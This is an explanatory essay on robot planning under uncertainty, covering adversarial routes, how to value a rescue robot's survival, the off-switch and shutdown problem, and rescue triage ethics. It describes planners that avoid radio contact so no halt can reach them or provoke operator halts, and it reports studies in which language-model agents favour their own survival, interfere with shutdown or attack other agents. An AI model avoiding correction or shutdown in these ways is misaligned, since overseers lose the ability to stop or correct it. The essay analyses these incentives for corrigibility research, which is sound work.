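A robot can at least detect that it has little experience of a place. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) makes a legged robot's planner avoid ground where the robot's foothold predictions are uncertain. In simulation and on real terrain, this gave up to 37% less error in judging which ground was passable than using the shape of the ground alone. The model, trained in simulation, ran on the real robot without retraining. The method makes the planner more cautious in the right places, but it doesn't ensure that a stated probability of 5% is correct.

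### An opponent who reacts

LaValle's *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models* explains that averages work when whatever causes the danger keeps behaving as it did in past trials, even if its behaviour varies at random or depends on what the robot does. They don't work when it changes its strategy from one trial to the next. Unlike a mine roof, a person who wants to stop the robot may study its habits and change strategy in this way.

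Suppose a robot carries medicine along one of two roads, and an attacker can ambush only one of them. The utilities are invented.

| | Ambush on main road | Ambush on back road |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes main road | −60 | 100 |
| Robot takes back road | 60 | −20 |

In the past, the attacker has chosen the main road one day in ten. The main road then scores 0.1 × (−60) + 0.9 × 100 = 84 and the back road −12, so the planner sends the robot down the main road every day. Once the attacker notices this pattern and chooses the main road every day too, the past record, though accurate, is out of date and every trip scores −60.

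A game model replaces the record with the attacker's options and looks for a strategy that does well against all of them. If the robot takes the main road with probability 1/3 and the back road with probability 2/3, it averages

1/3 × (−60) + 2/3 × 60 = 20 if the ambush is on the main road

1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × (−20) = 20 if the ambush is on the back road

Even an attacker who knows the odds can't push the average below 20. But an attacker who can see which road the robot takes can still move the ambush there, so worst-case planning is the right model in that case. The main road then scores −60 and the back road −20, so the robot should stay where it is unless it can hide its departure.

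Conformal methods have the same weakness even without an enemy. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with several robots that react to one another. If one widens its safety margin, the others move differently, and the data used to justify the margin no longer describe their behavior. The paper's method explicitly accounts for this shift, using an idea from work on adversarial attacks.

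### Tests that would settle the question

The most useful test would repeat the experiment with damaged robots on physical machines that walk complete routes. The team would record each predicted probability before the robot set out, then compare it with the result, including falls and losses. Some of the damage and some of the sites would have to be of kinds missing from the calibration data. The predictions would also have to beat making the same guess every time, which VLAConf's predictions did not clearly do in its physical test.

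Such a test doesn't have to measure every probability precisely, because the planner only needs to know which side of a threshold each one falls on. If the short corridor were as safe as the long way, the team could reject a loss rate of 22% with 95% confidence after 13 trips in a row without a loss. If its true loss rate were 25%, the team would need hundreds of trips to be sure the rate was above 22%, and would lose far more in wrecks than by choosing the wrong route.

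More trips along the same roads would not help with an attacker who adapts. The team would need people who try to stop the robot and can change their tactics after every trip.

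## What the robot's own survival should be worth

In the invented rescue, losing the robot carries a penalty of 60 points, which nobody has yet justified. The penalty should reflect what people lose along with the robot: the cost of a replacement, the missions it would still have carried out, and any harm its wreck does to others.

Suppose a new robot costs $200,000, and the owners would pay $20,000 per point, or $2 million for a clean delivery. There is an even chance that another rescue will be needed before the new robot arrives, and the old robot would have been worth 61 points in that rescue. A second worker is trapped further in, and a wreck in the short corridor would have a 20% chance of keeping rescuers from saving them.

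| Part of the price | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | $200,000 ÷ $20,000 | 10 |
| Missed missions | 0.5 × 61 | about 30 |
| Blocked corridor | 0.20 × 100 | 20 |
| Total | | about 60 |

The purchase price contributes least to the total. If the owners valued a clean delivery at $20 million, the replacement would count for 1 point instead of 10, and the total would still be above 35 points, where the planner switches to the long way.

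When owners set the penalty for a wreck, they are most likely to leave out the blocked corridor, because other people bear that harm. The harm also depends on the route. A wreck on the long way blocks nobody, so the penalty there is about 40, and the long way is worth 62 instead of 61. If a wreck in the corridor were certain to block it, the penalty there would be 140, and the corridor route would be worth 36 instead of 56.

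A penalty for losing a robot that included both its full purchase price and the value of all its future missions would count the same harm twice. An owner who buys a new robot misses only the missions before it arrives, while an owner who doesn't buy one saves the money but misses every later mission. For the same reason, a planner whose model already includes later missions needs a smaller penalty.

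### Prices that are too high or too low

A robot with a very high penalty for its own loss is useless in danger. Suppose 95 of every 100 trips on a route deliver the air cleanly and the other 5 destroy the robot. If a delivery earns 100 points and losing the robot subtracts 2,000, the route scores 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −5, so the robot stays outside. In Asimov's story, Speedy's makers made a similar mistake with the Third Law.

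Giving a robot's survival a very low value wastes robots on small tasks. Suppose a photograph of a side tunnel is worth 5 points, and the trip has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. If losing the robot subtracts L points, the trip's expected score is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1L, so the robot should go only if L is below 45. With L at 20 it goes, and the owners lose one robot for every nine photographs on average.

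The robot's future missions can justify only a limited penalty for losing it. On the long way, one trip in 20 destroys the robot, so it lasts 20 rescues on average. Each rescue is worth 64 points before any penalty for losses. Even if nobody ever replaced the robot and there was always another rescue, its future would be worth 20 × 64 = 1,280 points. The robot should stay out only if the penalty is higher than that. A real robot also wears out, so its future is worth less, and it makes no sense to keep it out of this rescue to save it for similar ones. To justify keeping it out, the owners would need a much better use for it, such as a second mine with more than 20 trapped workers whom no other robot could reach.

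### Why a planner scores higher when nobody can stop it

A commanded stop lowers the planner's score even if the stop itself is scored at zero, which seems natural because it leaves the robot intact. The long way is worth 61 points, and if the operator halts the robot at the entrance, the mission scores 0, so the halt lowers the score by 61 points. If the designer scored the halt as a loss, the mission would score −60 and the halt would lower the score by 121 points.

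A planner that only maximises expected value will therefore favour plans that make a halt less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the operator will halt the robot at the entrance to the long way. Another route is worth 58 points but has no radio reception, so no order can reach the robot there.

| How the planner treats a halt | Long way, with radio | Route without radio |
|---|---|---|
| As a loss | 0.9 × 61 − 0.1 × 60 = 48.9 | 58 |
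| At no charge | 0.9 × 61 = 54.9 | 58 |
| As if it will never happen | 61 | 58 |

Removing the penalty narrows the gap, but the planner still picks the route where nobody can stop the robot, even with no instruction to protect it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Stuart Russell co-wrote, repeats his line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats a human override as a loss whatever the goal is. That argument applies when the robot takes its goal as settled and the override as interference that carries no information.

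One remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is for the planner to score every plan as if no halt will come. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe related work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who found that some learning methods can still reach the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot, provided that the interruptions stay within certain limits. But a planner that scores plans this way also has no reason to keep the radio working, so it would not give up any points to protect the antenna from falling stones.

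Another remedy is to award points for a halt. At 50 points the planner still avoids halts, and at 70 it does better by causing one, for instance by driving erratically until the operator steps in. It is indifferent at exactly 61, but that break-even value changes with every step the robot takes towards the worker.

Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this difficulty, which Thorstad sets out and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under six assumptions, an agent that expects better results if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably act to prevent the press, and one that expects worse results if nobody does will press the button itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses making shutdown the main goal of an advanced system, but acknowledges that, as a side effect, the system might make major changes in the world to ensure that its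 shutdown plan succeeds.

Cullen and colleagues instead trained "neutral" agents, which have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad gives the example of a game that lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both of the game's coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, so it collects fewer coins on average. Cullen and colleagues count both agents as fully useful, because they compare each agent with the best possible result for the length of game it played. Thorstad objects that the neutral agent's losses can grow without limit as the extra moves become more valuable. A rescue robot trained this way might, on half of its missions, fail to fetch the spare battery it needs to reach the worker.

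Thorstad also points out that Thornley's model has no step in which a person asks the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which wants to eat something it has found in the street but drops it when told to. For a robot, an order to halt can also be a sign that something is wrong.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their model on this idea. A robot considering an action can do it at once, tell a person about it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know exactly how good the action is.

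Suppose the robot estimates that going into the mine is worth 61 points with probability 0.8 and −100 with probability 0.2. The bad case might be that the robot's vibrations would bring the roof down on rescuers in the next tunnel, a danger the operator knows about and the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | Going in is good (0.8) | Going in is bad (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in at once | 61 | −100 | 28.8 |
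| Wait for the operator | 61 | 0 | 48.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 20 points more than going in at once, because a well-informed operator stops the robot only when going in is bad. The planner would therefore give up as many as 20 points to keep the radio working, whereas a planner that ignores halts would give up nothing. In general, with an operator who always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

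Δ = min { P(U > 0) × average of U when U > 0, P(U < 0) × average of −U when U < 0 }

where U is the value of the action to the person. Here Δ is the smaller of 48.8 and 20. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot considers both good and bad values possible. A robot that is 99% sure of itself still gains by waiting, though only by 1 point.

The result depends on the operator's judgment. If the operator is wrong with probability e, whatever the state of the mine, waiting is worth

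0.8 × (1 − e) × 61 − 0.2 × e × 100 = 48.8 − 68.8e

This falls below 28.8 when e is above about 29%. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes.

| Robot's confidence that going in is good | Go in at once | Wait for a perfect operator | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28.8 | 48.8 | 29% |
| 95% | 52.95 | 57.95 | 8% |
| 99% | 59.39 | 60.39 | 1.6% |

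A robot that wrongly believes it is 99% sure would therefore ignore an operator who errs one time in 50, even if its true chance of being right is 80%. Such overconfidence is common in language models, as the tests of their own estimates showed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) presents a later version of the model and also concludes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

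People make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this. In their model the person approves an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 50, the operator wrongly halts a good mission 23% of the time and lets a bad one go ahead 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth 35.3, still better than going in at once. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting becomes

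Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × P(override)

S measures how strongly the person's chance of approving rises with the value of the action. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess, and the second term is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random. A radio fault that halts the robot on 10% of missions, good or bad, gives it no reason to wait, because waiting is then worth 0.9 × 28.8 = 25.9, less than the 28.8 from acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a person unfit to decide is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

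Making a robot less sure of what people want can make it less useful. A veto can stop a bad proposal but can't supply a better one, so a robot that doesn't know which of several routes people would prefer may propose the wrong one and be halted. In simulations with invented customers, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

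### Where the game's result weakens

The game has one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that with another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the mine, a sensor further along the passage might reveal whether going in is bad before the robot does any harm. A robot that trusted the sensor completely would get 48.8 points without the operator. Waiting for an operator who is wrong one time in ten would get it 41.9, so it would do better by cutting off the radio first.

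The robot may also know things the operator doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot that plays optimally still sometimes avoids shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person.

Here is an invented example of how this can happen. Suppose the robot's camera shows a sound roof on half of all missions and a doubtful roof on the rest. Independently of the roof, the operator's gauge shows ground movement on half of missions. Neither the robot nor the operator can see the other's reading. Going in is worth −100 if the roof is doubtful and the ground is moving, and 61 otherwise.

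If the robot always waits, the operator has to halt it whenever the ground moves, because going in is then worth −19.5 on average, and the plan as a whole is worth 30.5. If the robot goes straight in when the roof is sound and waits only when it is doubtful, the plan is worth 45.75. The best plan for both of them therefore bypasses the off switch on half of all missions. In this case the robot could describe what its camera shows, but the paper finds that limited communication can also make a robot defer less.

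Deference can leave people worse off when they misjudge their own interests. *The Veto Variable* cites a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational person better by inferring their preferences than by following their literal instructions. Engineers accept this drawback for emergency stops, because a button that the planner can override is little use in an emergency. The ISO standard on such stops doesn't prevent a planner from choosing a route without radio reception, though, so the designer still has to address the planner's incentive to avoid being stopped.

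### Valuing the robot for what it lets people do

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different goal, which is to maintain people's power to reach whatever goals they might have. They measure a person's power as

I = log₂ of the sum over possible goals of C^ζ

where C is the person's discounted chance of reaching a goal, and they suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who could be sure of reaching any one of eight goals has a power of 3, and someone with only one attainable goal has 0. The total for a group counts the weakest people most. With the formula's weighting parameter ξ set to 1, raising a trapped worker from 0 to 1 adds about ten times as much as raising a rescuer from 3 to 4.

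Under this objective, the robot's survival is worth only what it adds to people's power, which resembles counting the missions that would be missed if the robot were lost. Heitzig and Potham argue that such a robot would have reasons to follow orders, accept correction and protect both people and itself from harm. They support this with proofs and simplified examples and leave experiments to a companion paper. A rescue team using this objective would also have to supply an accurate model of how people behave.

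### How language models treat their own survival

When a language model chooses a robot's actions, the system may have no explicit penalty for losing the robot. Researchers can then only infer from the model's choices how much weight it gives to the robot's survival.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put simulated agents running on models from 2024 and 2025 on a grid and told them to collect a treasure in the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version but crossed a poison zone in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent that stepped into the zone would die soon.

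| Model | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison zone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as a survival instinct absorbed from human writing. The figures are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six runs per model and condition. The prompt gave no value for the treasure or the agent, so neither choice was clearly wrong. A robot that always crosses the poison may give its own survival too little weight, and one that never does may give it too much. In another of their tests, where two agents were running out of energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game, it attacked in 17%.

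Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found an even larger effect of wording. Five simulated agents share a fishery and vote on laws, and in the harshest version the lake can't feed all five. Rehm asked eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to vote on one fixed law that permanently removes a named agent. The ballots differed only in how scarce fish were, whether the law named the voter or another agent, and a short added note.

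| Note on the ballot | Voters who accepted their own removal, severe scarcity |
|---|---|
| Duty to the community | 91% |
| No note | 34% |
| Act in your own interest | 2.5% |

Each figure comes from 80 ballots, so 2.5% is two votes. Voters were sensitive to whether the sacrifice would help. When fish were plentiful, only 4% accepted their own removal without a note, and the note about duty made little difference. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the note about duty raised acceptance of the voter's own removal by about 36 percentage points and of another agent's by only 6. The note about self-interest lowered acceptance of the voter's own removal by 14 points and raised acceptance of another's by 13.

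The models reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every note, so the notes changed their votes without removing the concern. Rehm tested only one law in one setting, and the ballot included a question about ethics, which may have prompted some of those reports. Even so, the swing from 2.5% to 91% means that a line about teamwork in a robot's prompt could change the risks it takes as much as changing the penalty for loss would.

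Language models also show a bias towards their own survival in more ordinary decisions. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models trained to follow instructions favoured their own continued use over a better replacement, especially when the replacement was only slightly better. The lowest rate was 3.5%, from which the paper concludes that developers can reduce the bias without making models less capable. Some language models have also interfered with their own shutdown in tests, though Thorstad reports that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in three leading models.

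*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game about androids in conflict with people. Twelve models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, played six chapters as the android characters. Li and colleagues rated each option on three principles: preventing harm to people, obeying orders and preserving the android. A score of 0.5 on a principle means that the model's choices followed it and broke it in equal measure.

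Self-preservation scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Obedience scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.55, and only one model scored above 0.5. These scores partly reflect the game, whose story is about androids disobeying people, so they are poor evidence of how the models would respond to an order to halt in a mine.

In a short written dilemma, nearly every answer sacrificed an android to save a person. When the model had to shoot another android to get information that would protect people, seven of the twelve models refused more often than not. Li and colleagues then compared that written version with the matching scene in the game, which had images and dialogue. Nine of the twelve models changed their choices significantly, by a fairly lenient statistical test. In the written version, GPT-4.1 mini shot the android every time and o3 did so 87% of the time, but neither ever shot it in the game. A rescue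 team that asked a model in writing what it would sacrifice could therefore get an answer that differs from what the robot does when it sees the mine through its cameras.

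## When a robot should step in to protect someone

In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a robot finds a detective, Del Spooner, and a 12-year-old girl drowning after a car accident. It can save only one of them. It calculates that Spooner has a 45% chance of survival and the girl 11%, so it saves him and the girl drowns. Spooner distrusts robots from then on. He thinks an 11% chance was enough, and that a human would have tried to save the girl.

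The robot's defenders can point out that over a hundred such accidents, a robot that always helps the person in Spooner's position would save about 45 people, and one that always helps the girl would save about 11. Spooner objects both to the choice, because he thinks a child should come first, and to the robot making it by comparing two numbers. Many people would think well of a human rescuer who went to the child without comparing the odds. But a robot needs some rule, and a rule that puts children first is also a calculation, with a larger weight on the child's life.

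In *There Is No “I” in “Robot”*, Grau (2011) uses the film *I, Robot* to ask whether robots could be utilitarians. The film's central computer, VIKI, interprets Asimov's First Law as a duty to protect humanity as a whole and concludes that it must sacrifice some people. VIKI harms people who were not otherwise in danger, whereas the robot at the film's car accident only chose whom to help. A designer can let a robot consider how many lives it can save when it chooses whom to help, and still forbid it to harm anyone to save more.

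### The difference a rescue makes

The film's percentages are each person's chance of survival with the robot's help. To save as many people as possible, the robot also needs to know their chances without it. Suppose the man has a 45% chance with help and 40% without, while the girl has an 11% chance with help and none without.

| Robot's choice | Man survives | Girl survives | Expected survivors |
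|---|---|---|---|
| Help the man | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Help the girl | 40% | 11% | 0.51 |
| Help nobody | 40% | 0% | 0.40 |

Help adds 5 percentage points to the man's chance and 11 to the girl's, so the robot should go to the girl, although the man is more likely to survive either way. If p is a person's chance with help and q the chance without it, the robot saves more lives on average by helping A instead of B when

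p_A − q_A > p_B − q_B

By the film's figures, if the girl has no chance of surviving without help, helping Spooner is right as long as his chance without help is below 34%. A man trapped underwater in a car almost certainly has a lower chance than that, so the film's robot probably chose the rescue that saves more lives.

A person's chance of surviving without help is usually harder to estimate than their chance with it. Rescue services have records of the people they reached, but they rarely learn what would have happened without a rescue. A robot that learned only from those records would favour people who do well after a rescue, including many who would have survived anyway.

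The same correction applies to the worker in the invented rescue. So far a worker without air has counted for 0 points, which assumes that nobody else could help. If a second team has a chance b of getting there in time, staying out is worth 100b points and taking the long way is worth 61 + 35b. At b = 50%, sending the robot adds 28.5 points instead of 61. The robot should still go unless the second team's chance is above about 94%.

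### Fairness between victims

Saving the most lives is only one possible aim. The robot could instead toss a coin, giving each person the same chance of being helped. It could also hold a lottery weighted by how much each person stands to gain, try to give both the same chance of surviving, or always help the younger person. Assuming that neither person survives without help, these rules give the following results with the film's figures.

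| Rule | Chance the robot helps the man | Man survives | Girl survives | Lives saved per 100 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 100% | 45% | 0% | 45 |
| Lottery weighted by gain | 80% | 36% | 2% | 38 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 28 |
| Equal chances of survival | 20% | 9% | 9% | 18 |
| Younger person first | 0% | 0% | 11% | 11 |

The argument for a lottery is that the girl has as much claim to rescue as the man, and a robot that always goes for the largest gain gives her no chance. But people who didn't know whether they would be the man or the girl would want the largest gain, because someone equally likely to be either survives 22.5% of the time under that rule and 14% with a coin toss. This objection assumes that everyone is equally likely to be the one with the lower odds. If the same people always have the lower odds, for example because they use wheelchairs and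 take longer to free, they know in advance that the rule will leave them behind.

In a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff, cited in *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), people were more likely to want fairness put ahead of total welfare when an AI system, rather than a human, was sharing out scarce resources. A robot that uses a lottery should draw only once. If it drew again every second, it could turn back and forth between the two victims and reach neither, as Winfield's small robot sometimes did.

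Many people share Spooner's view that children should come first. The Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide survey about self-driving cars, found strong preferences for sparing more lives and for sparing the young, although the preference for the young was weaker in more collectivist cultures. De Luca-Baratta, who cites the survey in an essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, notes that such principles are too basic to settle most real cases. They don't settle how much lower a younger victim's chance of survival can be before the robot should save an older one instead.

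The film's robot would go to the girl only if her life counted for more than about 4.1 times as much as the man's (45 ÷ 11). Counting years of life instead of lives would still favor the man. If she would live another 70 years and he another 45, helping him saves about 20 years on average (0.45 × 45), and helping her saves about 8 (0.11 × 70). Someone who still prefers the girl must believe that children have a special claim, beyond the years they stand to lose.

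### A robot that causes the danger

Rewarding a robot for rescues can give it a reason to create emergencies. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that pushes a child into a lake to rescue the child. In their model, a rescued child is worth 0.5 and a child in the water −0.2. A robot that adds up these scores gains 0.3 by pushing the child in and pulling the child out, compared with 0 for leaving the child alone, and it can do this repeatedly.

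Yun and colleagues propose building the robot's responsibility into its utility by scoring the whole sequence of events instead of each state. They compare three formulas, and the table shows the scores when the baby is already in the water at the start.

| What the robot does | Average of all states | Blame | Blame, less for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the baby | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
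| Rescues it, pushes it in, rescues it again | 0.15 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The average doesn't penalise the push, but the two blame formulas do, because they count only the bad states that come after the starting state. They also give no credit for the original rescue, so a robot that leaves the baby in the water scores the same as one that saves it. Yun and colleagues found that none of the three formulas has all the properties they wanted, and they present their work as a call for more research.

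Measuring the difference the robot makes avoids both problems, as long as the comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. A dry baby beside a lake would have been fine, so the robot gains nothing by pushing it in and pulling it out, and risks a great deal. Rescuing a baby already in the water counts in full, because that baby would have drowned. If the robot instead measured from the baby's chances just after the push, it would again get credit for rescuing the baby from a danger it had caused.

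The comparison also needs to include what other people would have done. If a lifeguard stays on the beach because the robot is already swimming out, the robot can't count the swimmer as someone who would have drowned without it.

### When nobody can estimate the chances

All these rules need at least rough probabilities, which are sometimes unavailable. De Luca-Baratta calls a decision an "inscrutable grave risk scenario" if one possible outcome is a grave harm and nobody can work out how likely the outcomes are. One of his examples is throwing a brick off a roof on a foggy night without being able to see the street. Saving a child from a swimming pool is not inscrutable, because the rescuer has good reason to expect the child to live with help and drown without it.

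For inscrutable cases he proposes "risk consequentialism", which tells the agent to choose whatever seems least likely to lead to the worst outcome. He applies it to whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians. If buyers refused such cars, many people would go on dying in crashes that the cars could have prevented. Nobody knows whether buyers would refuse, but he thinks the chance is high enough that designers should make the car protect its passenger. He calls this an educated guess and would drop it if evidence showed that buyers didn't mind.

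The proposal works well for the brick because not throwing it removes the danger. A robot that could step in to help someone rarely has such an option. Suppose it hears knocking behind a rockfall and can't tell whether digging would free the person or bring down more rock. The worst outcome, the person's death, could follow from either digging or waiting. Under the rule, the robot should then do whatever seems less likely to kill the person, but nobody could compare those chances. The robot should probably look for more information, for example by listening for movement in the rock, as long as the person can survive the delay.

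### What people expect of a robot

Designers also have to consider how people will judge a robot that acts or stands by. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports three online experiments with about 2,000 people in total. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners, who would die unless someone diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one other miner. The decision fell to a repairman, an AI system, or a robot pictured as either mechanical or humanlike. Participants learned what the decision was and rated on a slider how much blame the decision-maker deserved.

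| Who decided | Experiment 1, diverted the train | Experiment 1, did nothing | Experiment 3, blocked the train | Experiment 3, did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 47.9 | 27.8 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 | 33.6 | 38.7 |

People blamed the man more than the mechanical robot for acting, and blamed the robot slightly more than the man for doing nothing. The difference was larger for acting in both experiments, which suggests that people are more willing to forgive a robot for sacrificing someone than to demand that it do so. The figures from the first experiment come from participants who read neutral wording, and the difference between man and robot disappeared when the story said that the train would go "toward the single miner".

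People judged only the mechanical-looking robot this way. They blamed the humanlike robot and the AI system in much the same pattern as the man. But the direct comparison between the two kinds of robot in the first experiment was not statistically significant. The second experiment, the largest of the three, did not reproduce the effect, and the result in the third was borderline. Between 23% and 36% of participants refused to blame a machine at all.

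Later evidence is mixed. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the act was. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 paper by Malle and others, which found across thirteen studies that people hold humans and robots to similar standards in such dilemmas but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing.

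In August 2025, Chen and Xie ran their own experiment with 1,002 American adults, using the same train scenario. They asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it was the right thing to do, and told some participants that engineers had programmed the robot.

| Who participants judged | Permissible to divert | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
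| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot to divert | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot alike until they heard about the engineers who programmed the robot. The fall from 78.7% to 65.3% is too large to be chance, though the gap between the engineers and the repairman is less certain. Chen and Xie suggest that programming the decision makes it a standing policy rather than a tragic exception, or that some people object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found the same reluctance across nine studies, including ones on driving, medical and military decisions. The stricter judgments are probably the better guide for a designer, because investigators and reporters would certainly mention the engineers after a real accident.

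In these train stories, helping four people means killing a fifth. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) studied a case closer to an ordinary rescue in *Innocence over utilitarianism*. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, everyone falls into the sea, and a human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. In eight experiments with 3,752 people, and a web survey of about 19,000, participants thought better of a robot that saved the fisherman than of one that saved the two men at fault. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally guilty, they preferred the robot to save two. They gave a human lifeguard more freedom to choose.

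A robot that followed these judgments would have to decide who caused an accident while people were drowning, and it would sometimes be wrong. It would also save fewer people. If the lifeguard were sure to save whomever it went to, one more person would die each time it chose the fisherman. A designer can reasonably leave this preference out, but the public will probably be angry when the robot saves the drunk men.

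People's feelings about a robot can also make them less willing to risk it in a rescue. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019) describes a study by the psychologists Sari Nijssen and Markus Paulus, who asked participants whether they would risk one individual (a human, a humanlike robot or an obvious machine) to save a group of injured people. The more human the robot seemed, the less willing participants were to sacrifice it. When they had read that the robot had feelings, many would have let the injured people suffer to spare it. In *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), Nijssen questions whether a robot built to help people should have this effect on them.

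The two university accounts give no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear. But an operator who feels sorry for the robot may hesitate to send it down the short corridor, as if its loss carried a higher penalty. IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?* reports that adults in Nijssen's experiments tended to save humanlike robots but distrusted them when their own lives were at stake. Both reactions are reasons to make a rescue robot look like a machine.

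### Noticing that someone needs help

A robot can step in only if it notices the need in time. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built ProAgent for this in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*. A small model watches a video stream and repeatedly decides whether to respond, while a larger one works out what to say or do. Yang and colleagues trained the small model on 20,258 internet videos, labelled to show when a response would be useful and when silence would be better.

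The system was tested on recorded videos against other systems. In some runs, the system was told what to watch for, and in others it was given only a standing role with general responsibilities. The F1 score combines the share of useful moments a system caught with the share of its responses that were warranted, and a perfect score is 100%.

| System | F1, told what to watch for | Unneeded responses per minute | F1, standing role only | Unneeded responses per minute |
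|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 42.4% | 0.04 | 33.5% | 0.18 |
| Claude | 36.2% | 2.05 | 27.9% | 1.53 |
| GPT-6 | 32.4% | 2.49 | 25.7% | 1.32 |
| Gemini | 31.6% | 2.29 | 22.6% | 0.82 |
| Dispider | 10.2% | 0.90 | 1.1% | 0.05 |

All the systems did badly on this measure, and most did worse when given only a standing role, which is closer to what a robot on watch would have. Dispider, an earlier system that also decides for itself when to speak, raised few false alarms, but with a standing role it hardly ever responded at a useful moment, so few false alarms alone prove little. The three large commercial models may also be too slow to help someone who is drowning or under a cracking roof. They took between 14.6 and 19.8 seconds on average to produce their first words, including network delays, compared with about 1.1 seconds for ProAgent.

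Yang and colleagues then ran 60 cases on a small robot, Reachy Mini. In 20 cases the robot had to guide someone through an activity, in 20 it had to warn of an emerging mistake or risk, and in 20 it had to approach a person who seemed to need something. They measured how far each response was from the right moment and scored, from 0 to 1, how completely the system did what the case required.

| System | Timing error, guidance | Timing error, warnings | Timing error, approaching people | Completion, warnings |
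|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.3 s | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.5 s | 1.6 s | 9.2 s | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.2 s | 2.4 s | 9.0 s | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.6 s | 4.1 s | 11.1 s | 0.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.3 s | 21.4 s | 10.1 s | 0.33 |

ProAgent was best throughout, but its own developers ran the comparison, and 20 cases of each kind is a small sample. The timing error also counts early and late responses the same, although a warning that could save someone if it came a second early may be useless a second late. The recorded examples are mild, such as a person slumping onto a sofa or leaving without a phone. Yang and colleagues caution that a timely response to recorded video doesn't establish any physical benefit, and that seeing a need doesn't give a system permission to act.

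### The harm a mistaken intervention does

A robot that pulls a person out of danger by force can injure them, and if there was no danger, the injury is all it achieves. Suppose a robot sees someone standing near the edge of a mine shaft. If the edge is giving way, the person has a 30% chance of survival alone, 70% if the robot shouts a warning and 90% if it drags them back. A life is worth 100 points. The shout costs 0.01 points for the disturbance, and dragging costs 3 points on average for injuries, whether or not the danger is real. If p is the probability that the edge is giving way, the gains over doing nothing are

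warn: 40p − 0.01

drag: 60p − 3

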